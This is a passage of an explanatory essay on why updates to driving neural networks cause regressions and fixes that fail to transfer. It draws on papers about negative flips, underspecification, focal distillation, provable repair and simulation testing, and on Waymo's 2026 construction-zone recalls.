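This makes it harder to attribute a regression to a particular change. When Yan and colleagues retrained a small network, ResNet-18, on the same data, 6.44% of the images were negative flips. When they moved from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50, the rate was 4.89%, and in a separate experiment that doubled the training data, it was 3.98%. Retraining with no deliberate change caused more negative flips than either improvement. A team that adds school-bus images, retrains and finds new failures at roundabouts therefore can't assume that the bus images caused them. It needs a control, a second model retrained without the new images.

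Starting training from existing weights keeps the new model closer to the old one but does not prevent negative flips. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned networks, meaning they continued training from weights learned earlier, and still found negative flips even when those weights came from the old model.

It would help to know beforehand which cases are at risk. In the same experiments, images that flipped tended to be ones on which a group of networks was uncertain, but uncertainty did not clearly separate them from the rest. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines signals for language models that take little compute, including the model's confidence and how far its output moved between versions, and finds no universal predictor of which samples will get worse.

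### Equal scores, different models

The flips between identically trained networks are partly due to noise on difficult images. The networks may also have learned different rules that happen to agree on the usual test, which would be more serious. In the toy example, the training data consisted of one school bus with flashing lights and a yellow body. Any two weights that add up to 1 give the right output for it. Training started with weights of 0.1 and 0.3 and ended at 0.4 and 0.6, so the car stopped for the yellow lorry. If the weights had started at 0.3 and 0.1, the same step would have ended at 0.6 and 0.4. The bus would still score 1, but the lorry would score 0.4 and the car would drive around it. The result for the lorry depends on the starting weights because the training data included no vehicle with only one of the two features.

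In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that perform about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. This matters when those models behave differently under other conditions. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. On ordinary test images, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on altered ones.

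These were the most severe alterations in the benchmark, and nobody would use a network with 19.7% accuracy in a car. The spread was much smaller for changes in brightness, at 0.3 points. However, the pattern also appeared in a larger, more accurate network that D'Amour and colleagues trained on far more data. Thirty versions fine-tuned from the same weights averaged 86.2% accuracy on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On images with altered contrast, they averaged 46.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

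A medical example is closer to changing a vehicle's sensors. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, varying only the random starting weights used in fine-tuning. The networks performed similarly on the camera types in the training data, but their performance varied more on a type absent from that data. Two of the networks predicted the probability of disease about equally reliably on the familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one.

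Because of underspecification, a retrained model can handle fog or a new camera differently from its predecessor, even if it came from the same procedure and scores at least as well on the same test set. This weakens the common argument that those two facts justify releasing it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend explicit tests for every required behaviour that the standard test does not guarantee. Such tests cover only requirements somebody has thought of, so testers would discover how the toy network treats yellow lorries only if they included one.

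### Training a new model to keep the old one's right answers

Ordinary training rewards correct answers whether or not the old model also got them right. Yan and colleagues proposed positive-congruent training, which changes the objective to reduce both errors and negative flips, the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

Their simplest attempt to reduce flips gave extra weight to images that the old model had classified correctly. It reduced flips only slightly on ImageNet and increased them on a dataset of plant and animal images. Information about which images the old model classified correctly is evidently not enough to keep the new model correct on similar images.

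Distillation passes on more information. Before a network names a class, it computes a score for every class, and distillation trains the new network to reproduce the old network's scores as well as the correct labels. Applied equally to all images, it also teaches the new network the old one's mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore developed focal distillation, which applies more pressure where the old model was right. For each training image, the loss is

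*L* = *L*(label) + [*α* + *β* × *c*] × ½‖*s*(new) − *s*(old)‖²

The first term is the usual loss against the correct label. In the second, *c* is 1 if the old model classified the image correctly and 0 otherwise, *s* is the list of scores, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between the two models' scores. The training program runs the old model on the image, computes both terms and adjusts only the new model's weights. With the paper's preferred values, *α* = 1 and *β* = 5, departing from the old scores is penalised six times as heavily on images the old model got right.

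An ensemble instead averages the scores of several networks that started from different random weights. Averaging cancels out much of the difference between training runs, so two ensembles agree more often than two single networks do. Yan and colleagues used 16 networks in the old ensemble and 16 in the new one.

The table shows the results of training ResNet-18 twice on the same ImageNet data. The old model had an error rate of 30.24%, and the old ensemble had an error rate of 26.07%. The positive flips are calculated from the error rates and the negative flips.

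| Method | New error rate | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| Extra weight on the old model's right answers | 29.34% | 5.72% | 6.62% |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.12% | 3.90% | 3.02% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% |
| Ensembles of 16 | 25.98% | 1.70% | 1.79% |

Focal distillation removed nearly two-thirds of the negative flips and about two-thirds of the positive flips, while slightly increasing error. Much of its success here therefore came from making the new network behave more like the old one, which does little harm when the new network is no more accurate.

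The trade-off is clearer in an upgrade from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50. Focal distillation cut the negative flips from 4.89% to 2.92%, but by the same calculation the positive flips fell from 9.28% to 6.63%. It therefore avoided about 2 new errors per 100 images but lost between 2 and 3 corrections. This may be worthwhile for a photo app whose users notice every new mistake. In a car, it depends on whether the lost corrections include the failure that prompted the update. The old model was wrong on that failure, and the basic weight *α* still pulls the new model towards the old model's answer.

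Removing the basic weight (*α* = 0, *β* = 1) did not solve the problem. The rate of negative flips was 5.25%, which Yan and colleagues attributed to the new model having to learn the old one's behaviour from all images, including those it got wrong. Raising *β* to 20 increased the error rate to 33.55% and negative flips to 6.94%, worse than ordinary retraining. None of the methods helped much when the new model had to learn 500 additional categories. The better version of focal distillation reduced negative flips from 8.05% to 7.07%, and ensembles reduced them to 6.72%.

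Ensembles avoid the loss of accuracy, but 16 networks need roughly 16 times the computation of one. Yan and colleagues considered this impractical for large systems and treated the ensemble result as a target for methods that need less computation. Computing limits are even tighter in a vehicle because it has to process each camera image before the next arrives. The old model must also have been an ensemble, so a team has to adopt the method one release before it benefits.

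Among later papers, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* concentrates on updates that add categories, where the new classes crowd the old ones and shrink their margins. Another approach averages the weights of the old and new models, using a mixing factor to control how far the update departs from the old version. *RAGFlip* (2026) credits this approach to Schumann and colleagues in 2024, but studies a case where averaging is impossible because an independently trained component replaces the old one. The component is a retriever, the part of a question-answering system that finds relevant documents. Replacing it can improve average results while worsening the results for individual queries.

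Other researchers keep the old model in use. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that run both versions and choose between their answers or combine them case by case. It also cites work by Xie and colleagues that treats the update as a constrained optimisation problem, keeping the negative flip rate at zero or below a fixed limit. In practice they relax the constraint into an extra training term, so training aims for the limit but doesn't guarantee it. The paper's own system, ReFrain, leaves the answering model unchanged and only adds the option of declining to answer. It can still lose a right answer by declining, but it can't replace one with a new wrong answer. The equivalent for a car would be to slow down, stop or ask for remote help, each of which carries its own risks in traffic.

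All these measurements concern single answers from classifiers, language models or search systems. A low flip rate on the exact test inputs may also not hold when those inputs are slightly altered. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates that reduce robustness, making the new model easier to mislead with such alterations than the old one, which counting flips on the unaltered inputs would miss.

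### When one learned component feeds another

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google summed up their experience of maintaining machine learning systems as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the typical values of one input change, training may give every other input a different weight. They applied the same principle to training settings, data selection and the rule for when to stop training. The principle is too strong if taken literally, since the step on the bus did not affect the grey car in the toy example. But it is a sensible default for testing because engineers rarely know beforehand which cases a change will leave unaffected.

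The most relevant examples from Sculley and colleagues involve one model that uses another's output. Suppose a distance estimator reads 10% too long, and a braking model trained on those readings has adapted to the error. If the estimator's team corrects it, the braking model will receive shorter distances than before and brake too early. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old output until the team has fully checked the new one, though this means maintaining both versions.

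In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show that improving one component can make a system worse even when the second model is retrained on the corrected output. Their system estimated depth from pairs of camera images and passed the result to separate detectors for cars and pedestrians. They reduced the depth model's average error from 1.28 to 1.21 and retrained the detectors. On KITTI, a standard set of driving recordings, one car detector's score fell from 39.91 to 38.75 and another's from 33.64 to 32.78. For pedestrians, the score of the first type of detector fell from 34.42 to 27.64, while that of the second was almost unchanged on the same measure.

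The car result occurred because the new depth model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most cars in the data were. The improvement in average error came from the closer range, which mattered less to the car detector.

The pedestrian result is harder to explain, because Wu and colleagues scored pedestrian detection only within 20 metres, where depth had improved. They suspected that the detectors had not benefited because their training also included distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When they trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the better depth model raised both scores, from 30.53 to 34.20 and from 44.10 to 46.14.

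### A new perception model with an old driving policy

In many end-to-end systems, the perception part passes on a latent representation, a list of numbers whose meaning arises only during training, unlike depth, which engineers can state in metres. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a team updates the perception part and leaves the rest of the system alone.

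The perception model turns camera and lidar data into a latent representation. A second network predicts how the situation will develop, and a policy network, trained by trial and error in simulation, chooses the driving actions. The test used one scenario in the CARLA driving simulator, in which the car turns right at a junction without signals and merges into dense traffic from the left. Each route is about 300 metres long. The main measure, a driving score out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other faults. The original system scored 98.58 and completed every route.

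Li and colleagues then updated the perception model in three alternative ways. They retrained it from new random weights, changed the number and positions of the cameras, or replaced it with a model trained on nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings. For each update, they first left the downstream networks unchanged and then tried several repairs. They retrained these networks from random weights, fine-tuned them from their old weights, or used stitching, which leaves the networks unchanged and inserts a small translator that converts the new representation into the old format. The linear version is a single matrix fitted to 2,048 pairs of old and new representations. The convolutional version is a small network layer that also learns from labelled simulator data.

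| Change to the perception model | No repair | Retraining | Fine-tuning | Linear stitching | Convolutional stitching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random start | 34.91 | 99.12 | 96.24 | 96.00 | 98.51 |
| Different cameras | 15.31 | 97.56 | 97.97 | 43.79 | 91.19 |
| Trained on real recordings | 34.76 | 35.10 | 31.35 | 35.63 | 89.88 |

The first row is the most instructive for testing because nothing was wrong with the new perception model by ordinary standards. Li and colleagues measured how well a decoder network could turn each model's representation back into a map of the surroundings. With its own decoder, the new model scored 0.586, against 0.593 for the old one. With the old model's decoder, it scored 0.203. The two models held much the same information but arranged it differently, and the policy could use only the old arrangement. A team that tested perception alone would have approved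 an update that cut the driving score by almost two-thirds. A single matrix restored most of the performance, so the difference in arrangement must have been fairly simple.

After the camera change, the matrix was no longer enough, but the convolutional translator recovered most of the lost performance. Retraining scored higher but took 22.18 hours and 70,000 steps in the simulator, while the translator took 0.91 hours to fit and needed no further simulator driving.

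In the third row, translation seems to succeed where complete retraining fails, but some of its advantage probably comes from additional training on CARLA. The convolutional translator learned from labelled CARLA data, while the retrained policy used unaltered features from a perception model that performed poorly in the simulator. A fairer comparison would also have retrained the perception model on the same data.

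The study covers one scenario and one type of policy, which Li and colleagues describe as particularly sensitive to changes in the representation, so other systems may lose less. The original system completed every route, so any route that the repaired system fails to complete is a negative flip. After the change of cameras, the system with the convolutional translator completed 97.11% of the route distance on average, so it must have failed to complete at least one route. The average doesn't show how many routes it failed to complete or what the car did on them, and a team would need to know both before deciding whether to release the system.

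## Why a fix for one scenario may not carry over to similar ones

Retraining a network on one failed encounter changes its behaviour in other scenes, and engineers want some of that change. A fix for one stopped school bus is of little use unless it also works for other buses, on other streets and in the rain. A fix transfers if it corrects the same failure in scenarios that were not in the training data but call for the same response. The Zune fix transfers to later leap years because they run through the same lines of code. A network has no such lines, and training directly adjusts its answers only on the training examples.

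### When two scenes are the same

A person would consider two scenes the same if, in both, children are boarding a stopped school bus and the car has to wait. How similarly a network responds to the two scenes depends on how closely they match in the features it relies on, and a person might not think of those features at all.

The two-weight network from the previous section stops the car when the score is above 0.5. One training step on a school bus in daylight raised the weight for flashing red lights (*w*₁) from 0.1 to 0.4 and the weight for a yellow body (*w*₂) from 0.3 to 0.6. Suppose the car then meets the same bus on a dark morning, when its camera picks up the lights but not the yellow body.

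| Scene | Right action | Score before repair | Score after the daylight clip | Score after two more clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School bus in daylight | stop | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| School bus in the dark | stop | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Parked yellow lorry | drive around | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The repair raised the score of the bus in the dark only from 0.1 to 0.4, so the car still drives on. A thousand more daylight clips would change nothing, because the network already scores them at exactly 1 and the loss is zero. Two clips that separate the features would help. A step on the bus in the dark raises *w*₁ to 0.7, and a step on the parked lorry, with a target of 0, lowers *w*₂ to 0.3. The car then handles all three scenes correctly.

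The yellow body is a shortcut feature, meaning that it goes with the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason the answer is right. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many of deep learning's problems result from networks learning such shortcuts. According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), networks tend to learn whatever easy features are enough for the training task, such as background or texture, so their predictions for the same object can change with its surroundings. More data does little to fix this if the new data share a bias, such as similar backgrounds.

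The data used to repair a network are likely to come from similar settings. Austin's bus cameras, for example, recorded violations in one city, around school hours. A network retrained on those recordings might learn to stop for buses only on streets that look like Austin's, and it would still pass every test drawn from the same cameras.

### From a failure to new training data

A repair usually begins when a person or a program flags a failure in a recorded drive. Engineers search the fleet's recordings for similar clips, label each with the right answer, retrain the network on the old and new data, and rerun the failed scene along with the older tests. Waymo's 2025 post on demonstrably safe AI describes a largely automated version of this process. A learned component called the Critic flags poor driving, and the company generates better alternatives as training data, then tests the retrained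 software in simulation before release.

The search for similar clips largely determines what the network can learn from the repair. One common method uses a network to convert each clip into a list of numbers, then retrieves the clips with the closest lists. This finds scenes that the converting network encodes similarly. Starting from a clip of a bus in daylight, such a search might return yellow lorries and miss the bus in the dark, which is the clip the repair needs.

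Labelling a driving decision is also harder than labelling an object. For a large Waymo study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) took 30-second segments from nearly 6 million drives and filtered them for validity, interest and diversity. They used only drives by human safety drivers and labelled each segment with what the driver did next. A recording of a driverless car passing a school bus shows the wrong decision, so a team would have to find a human drive through a similar scene or construct the correct path itself.

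The new clips are also few. The Waymo study used 59.8 million segments, so 1,000 added clips would be about one in 60,000. They will hardly affect training unless engineers repeat them or give them extra weight. But if engineers give them too much weight, the network may fit details peculiar to those clips, which could also keep the fix from carrying over to similar scenarios.

A hand-written rule doesn't depend on examples in this way. Waymo did not need clips of other streets to make its new order of priorities apply there, and an engineer can read a rule's conditions to see where it does not apply. But the rule takes effect only after the learned perception component has recognised the bus, so how far the fix carries over depends on how well that component recognises buses in new settings.

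### Calculating a repair instead of training one

Another approach is to calculate new weights that are certain to correct the failure. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, developed such a method and judged it by three measures:

efficacy = the repaired network's accuracy on the repair set, the inputs it was meant to fix

generalisation = the gain in accuracy on similar inputs outside the repair set

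drawdown = the loss of accuracy on inputs unlike those in the repair set

The calculation is difficult in an ordinary network because the output doesn't change linearly with each weight. In a common design, each unit passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero, so changing a weight can switch units on or off as well as alter the numbers that pass through them.

Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects with two copies of the network. One copy keeps the old weights and determines which units are on. The other computes the output, and the repair changes one of its layers. For any fixed input, the output then varies linearly with the changes in that layer, so each requirement becomes a linear inequality.

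In their smallest example, a network outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The repair must bring the first output between −1 and −0.8 and the second between −0.2 and 0. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the changes to three weights, the conditions are

−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5*a* ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5*a* + 1.5*b* + *c* ≤ 0

The first condition requires *a* to be at least 0.6. With *a* = 0.6, the second requires 1.5*b* + *c* to be at least 1.7. If the size of a repair is the sum of the changes regardless of sign, the smallest repair is *a* = 0.6, *b* ≈ 1.13 and *c* = 0. Linear programming, a standard method for problems of this form, can find the smallest solution to thousands of such conditions or prove that no solution exists. Ordinary training can't prove that a repair is impossible, so if training fails, the team can't tell whether different settings would have worked.

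Sotoudeh and Thakur first tried the method on SqueezeNet, an image classifier that was 93.6% accurate on ordinary photographs from nine categories but 18.6% accurate on 752 unusually difficult ones. They could repair all 752 by changing any one of seven layers. For two other layers, the method proved that no repair existed, and for another it ran out of time. The best repair lowered accuracy on the ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning also corrected all 752, but lowered that accuracy by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings. The difficult photographs had no common feature, so the experiment could not test whether a repair generalised to similar ones.

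Sotoudeh and Thakur measured whether a repair carries over to similar cases in an experiment with handwritten digits in fog. The network was 96.5% accurate on clear digits and 19.5% accurate on 10,000 foggy ones. For the repair set, they drew a line in the space of images from each of 100 clear digits to its foggy version, so each line included every strength of fog in between. The calculated repair covered every point on those lines, while fine-tuning used a sample of the points.

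| Method | Accuracy lost on clear digits (points) | Accuracy gained on other foggy digits (points) | Resulting accuracy on other foggy digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated repair, second layer | 2.4 | 42.9 | 62.4% |
| Calculated repair, third layer | 5.9 | 46.0 | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning, larger step size | 31.4 | 37.7 | 57.2% |
| Fine-tuning, smaller step size | 3.2 | 60.0 | 79.5% |

A repair guaranteed to work on its target cases can still fail on similar ones, so transfer has to be measured separately. After the calculated repairs, the network provably reads the 100 chosen digits correctly at every strength of fog, but it still misread more than a third of the other foggy digits. Fine-tuning with the smaller step size had no guarantee but transferred better, and it did less damage than the calculated repair of the third layer. With only ten lines in the repair set, both calculated repairs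 transferred slightly better than fine-tuning and did less damage.

Transfer was much better in a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired it on ten flat slices of its input space. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 similar failures and broke none of 5,466 other cases that the original network had handled correctly. Fine-tuning corrected 5,250 of the similar failures but broke 650 of the other cases.

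The aircraft network takes five numbers that describe the encounter, so engineers can state precisely which encounters a safety rule covers. But nobody can describe every camera image of a closed lane as a line or slice through the space of pixels. These networks were also small; SqueezeNet has about 728,000 weights, while the largest model in Waymo's 2025 study had 118 million.

### Holding back half of the variants

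A team can measure whether a fix carries over to similar scenes without knowing which features the network uses. Suppose a car drives past a ramp-closure sign, and the team builds 200 variants of the scene from 20 sites, with ten combinations of light, weather and traffic at each. The old release fails all 200. The team trains on 100 variants and holds back the other 100 for testing. The results below are invented for illustration.

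| How the team divides the variants | Training variants passed | Held-back variants passed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 98 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| By site, with ten sites in each half | 98 of 100 | 64 of 100 |

A random division puts about five variants from each site in each half, so the network can pass many held-back variants by recognising the site. Dividing by site prevents this, and the drop from 92 to 64 suggests that part of what the network learned from the repair is specific to the sites it trained on.

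Even the 64 passes overstate the effect of the repair. The team chose variants that the old release failed, and retraining alone would correct some of them by chance. When Yan and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 on unchanged data, the new copy correctly classified about 21% of the images that the old one had misclassified. The team therefore needs a control retrained without any of the 200 variants. If the control passes 21 of the held-back variants, the repair accounts for 43 of the 64 passes.

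The result is also less precise than one from 100 independent tests, because variants from the same site tend to pass or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.3, using ten variants per site multiplies the variance by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 100 tests give about as much information as 27 independent ones. The 95% interval around 64% then runs from about 46% to 82%. With 100 held-back variants from 100 different sites, it would run from about 55% to 73%. Adding new sites therefore improves precision more than adding weather changes at old ones.

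A network that avoided every ramp with an orange sign nearby would pass all 200 variants. The team therefore also needs scenes that look like the failed scene but require a different response, such as an open ramp next to a closed one.

### When the test suite shapes the network

The held-back variants measure transfer only as long as they have no influence on the network's training. Suppose the team studies the 36 failures, collects more clips that resemble them, retrains and tests again. After a few rounds, the network may pass all 100 variants, although none of the variants entered the training data. The team has then overfitted the network to its own tests, and the score no longer indicates how the network will handle closures at other sites.

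Choosing among candidate networks has a similar effect. Suppose a team trains 20 networks that would each pass 90% of all variants, and tests them on the same 100 variants. If their results vary independently, the best network will pass about 95 on average, by luck. The team would release that network believing it fails about 5% of variants, when it actually fails 10%.

A regression suite is especially likely to miss a fix that doesn't carry over to similar scenarios, because engineers build the suite from past failures and train the software on the same failures. SQLite's developers can keep adding tests for old bugs without this problem, because a programmer could pass a test without fixing the bug only by writing a special case, which a colleague could see in the code. Training can have the same effect as a special case without anyone intending or noticing it.

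A suite can still check that known failures stay fixed even if the software has overfitted to it. But to estimate how well a fix carries over to similar scenarios, a team needs fresh scenes, such as events recorded after it collected the training data, and it should score each candidate on them only once. Setting these scenes aside is hard when failures are rare, because every clip kept for testing is one fewer for training.

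In practice, tuning and test scenarios are seldom completely separate. Baniodeh and colleagues adjusted how strongly each model favoured progress along the route, apparently using the same simulated scenarios on which they later counted failures. This overlap probably had little effect, because they chose the setting to make the models equally assertive, not to minimise failures, and adjusting a single number leaves little room for overfitting.

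### The construction-zone recall

Waymo's construction-zone recall of June 2026 looks at first like a fix that didn't carry over to similar scenarios. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one of its cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs on 11 April and drove past them into a planned freeway construction zone. Five similar events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced what it called operational mitigations, including better awareness of freeway closures and response to them.

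On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a lane closure and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles.

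The two sets of events may have had little in common for the software, although a person would group them together because in both a car entered a part of the freeway that workers had closed. In Phoenix, the cars missed signs at a ramp. In the Bay Area, they drove through a row of cones beside their own lane, possibly to avoid something the software ranked as a greater hazard. Better recognition of ramp signs would not have changed that ranking.

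Waymo described the April measures as operational and mentioned no retraining, so the two sets of events don't show that retraining failed to transfer. If those measures consisted mainly of telling the cars about scheduled closures, they would have helped only at sites on the schedule, and Waymo did not say whether the Bay Area closure was on it. Seven cars at one closure may also provide little more evidence than one independent failure, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place.

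The June remedy was much broader. In its 17 June report to NHTSA, Waymo promised only software improvements and additional operational protocols. According to the 2 July version, the new software improved the recognition of freeway construction zones, gave them more appropriate priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Slowing down is useful even when recognition is late or uncertain. Waymo also enabled more remote assistance for cars that entered a construction zone. The update reached all vehicles capable of driverless operation by 29 June. Waymo did not state whether it had retrained a network, written new rules or both.

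On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The next day, a Waymo car on a San Francisco freeway tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding up traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The DMV linked the latest incidents to those of 18 May. Waymo stressed that the Route 101 encounters caused no injuries or collisions.

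On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The company said that a car may enter a closed lane in "unusual circumstances" and keep driving in it. It was still working on a remedy. Rivers (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488 in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

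The Burlingame incident is better evidence of failed transfer than the May incidents because it followed a software remedy aimed at the whole class. It shows that the remedy did not cover every closure, but not whether the June mechanisms had returned or a new one had appeared, or whether the remedy had lowered the failure rate. Waymo's cars drove on freeways for about 19 weeks between 25 June, when the company began to resume freeway service, and 5 November. Nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly in that time.

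### Whether larger models solve the problem

Some developers would object that networks learn shortcuts because their training data is narrow. If every bus in the training data is yellow and seen in daylight, a network can recognize buses by their color, but a network trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of traffic needs features that work in many settings. On this view, engineers should put less effort into repairing individual failures and more into training larger models on broader data, which would prevent many of those failures.

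Waymo's 2025 study offers some of the best driving evidence for this. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models of one design, with between 900,000 and 118 million weights, on data from 447,000 hours of driving. They then adapted models from the series to drive a simulated car in 30-second scenarios. Some of the other road users repeated recorded movements, while others reacted to the car. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell steadily as the computation used in training, *C*, increased, roughly following

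failures ≈ *a* × *C*⁻ᵇ + *K*

where *a*, *b* and *K* are positive constants fitted to the results. The models shared one design and one training objective, so the improvement is hard to attribute to anything but scale.

Baniodeh and colleagues also found that models trained only on the movements of other road users could predict the path of Waymo's own car reasonably well. Ten miles of observing others were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. Waymo's vehicles collected all the data, though, so the observed traffic was always near a Waymo car.

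Given these results, larger models plausibly generalise better on average, but they may not improve within every scenario class. The failure count covers a mixture of scenarios, so it could fall by a third while failures at closed ramps stayed the same. The models also received a simplified description of the scene (road lines, traffic lights, and the positions and movements of road users) instead of camera images, so the study doesn't test whether larger models are better at recognising a closure sign or a row of cones. Problems with recognising these were part of what went wrong in Phoenix and the Bay Area.

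Scaling up training also adds rare examples slowly if the mixture of data stays the same. Baniodeh and colleagues estimate that the optimal number of training examples grows as computation to the power 0.44, so ten times the computation calls for only about 2.8 times as many examples. A type of closure that appeared 100 times would then appear about 280 times. They note that ordinary manoeuvres such as driving straight dominate the data, and they leave open whether choosing more difficult scenarios would let models learn from less data. They also cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues that found significant gains from increasing the share of rare scenarios. That finding supports both broader data and the repair loop, which deliberately collects such scenarios.

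If the constant *K* reflects a real limit, some failures will remain however much computation a team uses. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that it comes mainly from the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and simplified scene descriptions, in which case better data would lower it. Their experiments covered too narrow a range of computation to establish that failures follow a power law. They also cite a study by Yao and colleagues in which the largest models overfitted.

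Waymo's training data for the study already included construction zones, road closures and freeways. The company's cars still entered closed lanes in 2026, although it has not disclosed how closely the software in those cars resembles the models in the study. A direct test would repeat the experiment with 200 variants on models of increasing size, splitting the variants by site each time. If scale solves the problem, the performance gap between the training sites and the held-back sites, which the 2025 study did not measure, should shrink as the models grow.

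## Why a stored driving test may not give a reliable verdict

The ramp-closure example assumed that each of the 200 variants ends in a clear pass or failure. A tester can get a clear result from the Zune by setting a number and reading a date. A driving test also needs camera images and other traffic, both of which depend on what the car does. A team can take these from a recording or generate them in a simulator, but either method can produce a wrong verdict.

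### Replaying a recording

In log replay, a team runs new software on recorded sensor data or traffic, and the other road users repeat what they did in the recording. This works well for a component such as a traffic-light detector, because its output doesn't change the images it receives.

Replay is less reliable for the software that steers and brakes. Suppose the recorded car held a steady 15 m/s (54 km/h), with another car 20 m behind it at the same speed. At the same point on the road, the new release brakes at 3 m/s². The recorded follower carries on at 15 m/s, so after *t* seconds the gap in metres is

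gap = 20 − ½ × 3 × *t*²

The gap closes after √(40/3) ≈ 3.7 seconds, and the follower hits the car at a relative speed of 11 m/s. A real driver who reacted after 1.5 seconds and then braked at 4 m/s² would have stopped about 7 m behind. The team might therefore reject a new release for a collision that an attentive driver would have avoided, even if the release was right to brake.

Replay can also hide failures. A recorded driver who slowed to let the car merge under the old release will slow in every replay, even if the new release forces its way in without signalling. The camera images were also recorded along the old release's path, so they no longer match the car's position once the new release takes a different path.

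In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how often replayed traffic hits a car that departs from the recording. They took 2,636 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of real drives, and gave the car a plausible new path that changed its speed, direction or position across the road. In 83.46% of the scenarios, at least one of the other vehicles hit the car while repeating its recorded movements. The figure would be much lower for a typical update, because the researchers deliberately chose paths that conflicted with the recorded traffic. They also chose only conflicts that the other drivers could reasonably avoid, so most of these collisions are weak evidence of how safe the new path would be on a real road.

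A related method, open-loop replay, compares the software's planned path with the recorded one but never lets the car follow the plan. *WorkIng* (2026), a set of tests for highway work zones, points out that the recording fixes the car's progress along the route. A planner that would stop at the first cone and stay there still moves through the work zone at the recorded speed, so the test can't show whether a release avoids collisions by hardly moving.

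Some researchers still prefer replay for testing. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its model with reacting traffic but tests it with replayed traffic, so that the score doesn't also depend on the traffic model's accuracy. Replay makes tests repeatable, but its error grows as the car departs from the recording. In the braking example, the car is 1.5 m behind its recorded position after one second and 6 m behind after two. A team could discard the verdict when the difference passes some limit, but it would lose the tests in which the update changed the driving most.

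### Traffic that reacts

In closed-loop simulation, the software's actions change what happens next. The simulator moves the car, updates the other road users and generates new sensor data for the software, usually many times a second. The follower in the example can now brake, but a traffic model determines when and how hard.

The simplest traffic models are sets of rules. The Intelligent Driver Model, a common choice, sets each vehicle's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the difference between their speeds. Other models are neural networks trained on recorded traffic. *nuPlan-R* (2025) compared the two types with the same planner driving the tested car. The rule-based vehicles reacted late in complex traffic and collided with the tested car more often than the learned ones did. A team that only switched from rule-based to learned traffic could therefore see fewer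 collisions without improving its driving software.

A learned traffic model can look realistic and still react badly to the car being tested. According to Zhang and colleagues, the best-known benchmark for such models, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, scores them on how closely they reproduce the statistics of recorded traffic. In the benchmark, the traffic model also controls the tested car, so it can coordinate all the vehicles to avoid collisions. In a real test, the driving software controls the car and may do something the traffic model didn't predict. As the car moves further from anything in the recordings, the traffic model has less relevant training data.

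Zhang and colleagues fix the tested car's path in advance and score only how the other vehicles respond. They count a collision against the traffic model only if the other vehicle's position and heading show that it was at fault. A team testing driving software also needs to determine who caused each collision, because if a simulated driver runs into a correctly stopped car, the fault is in the simulator.

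### Images that no camera would record

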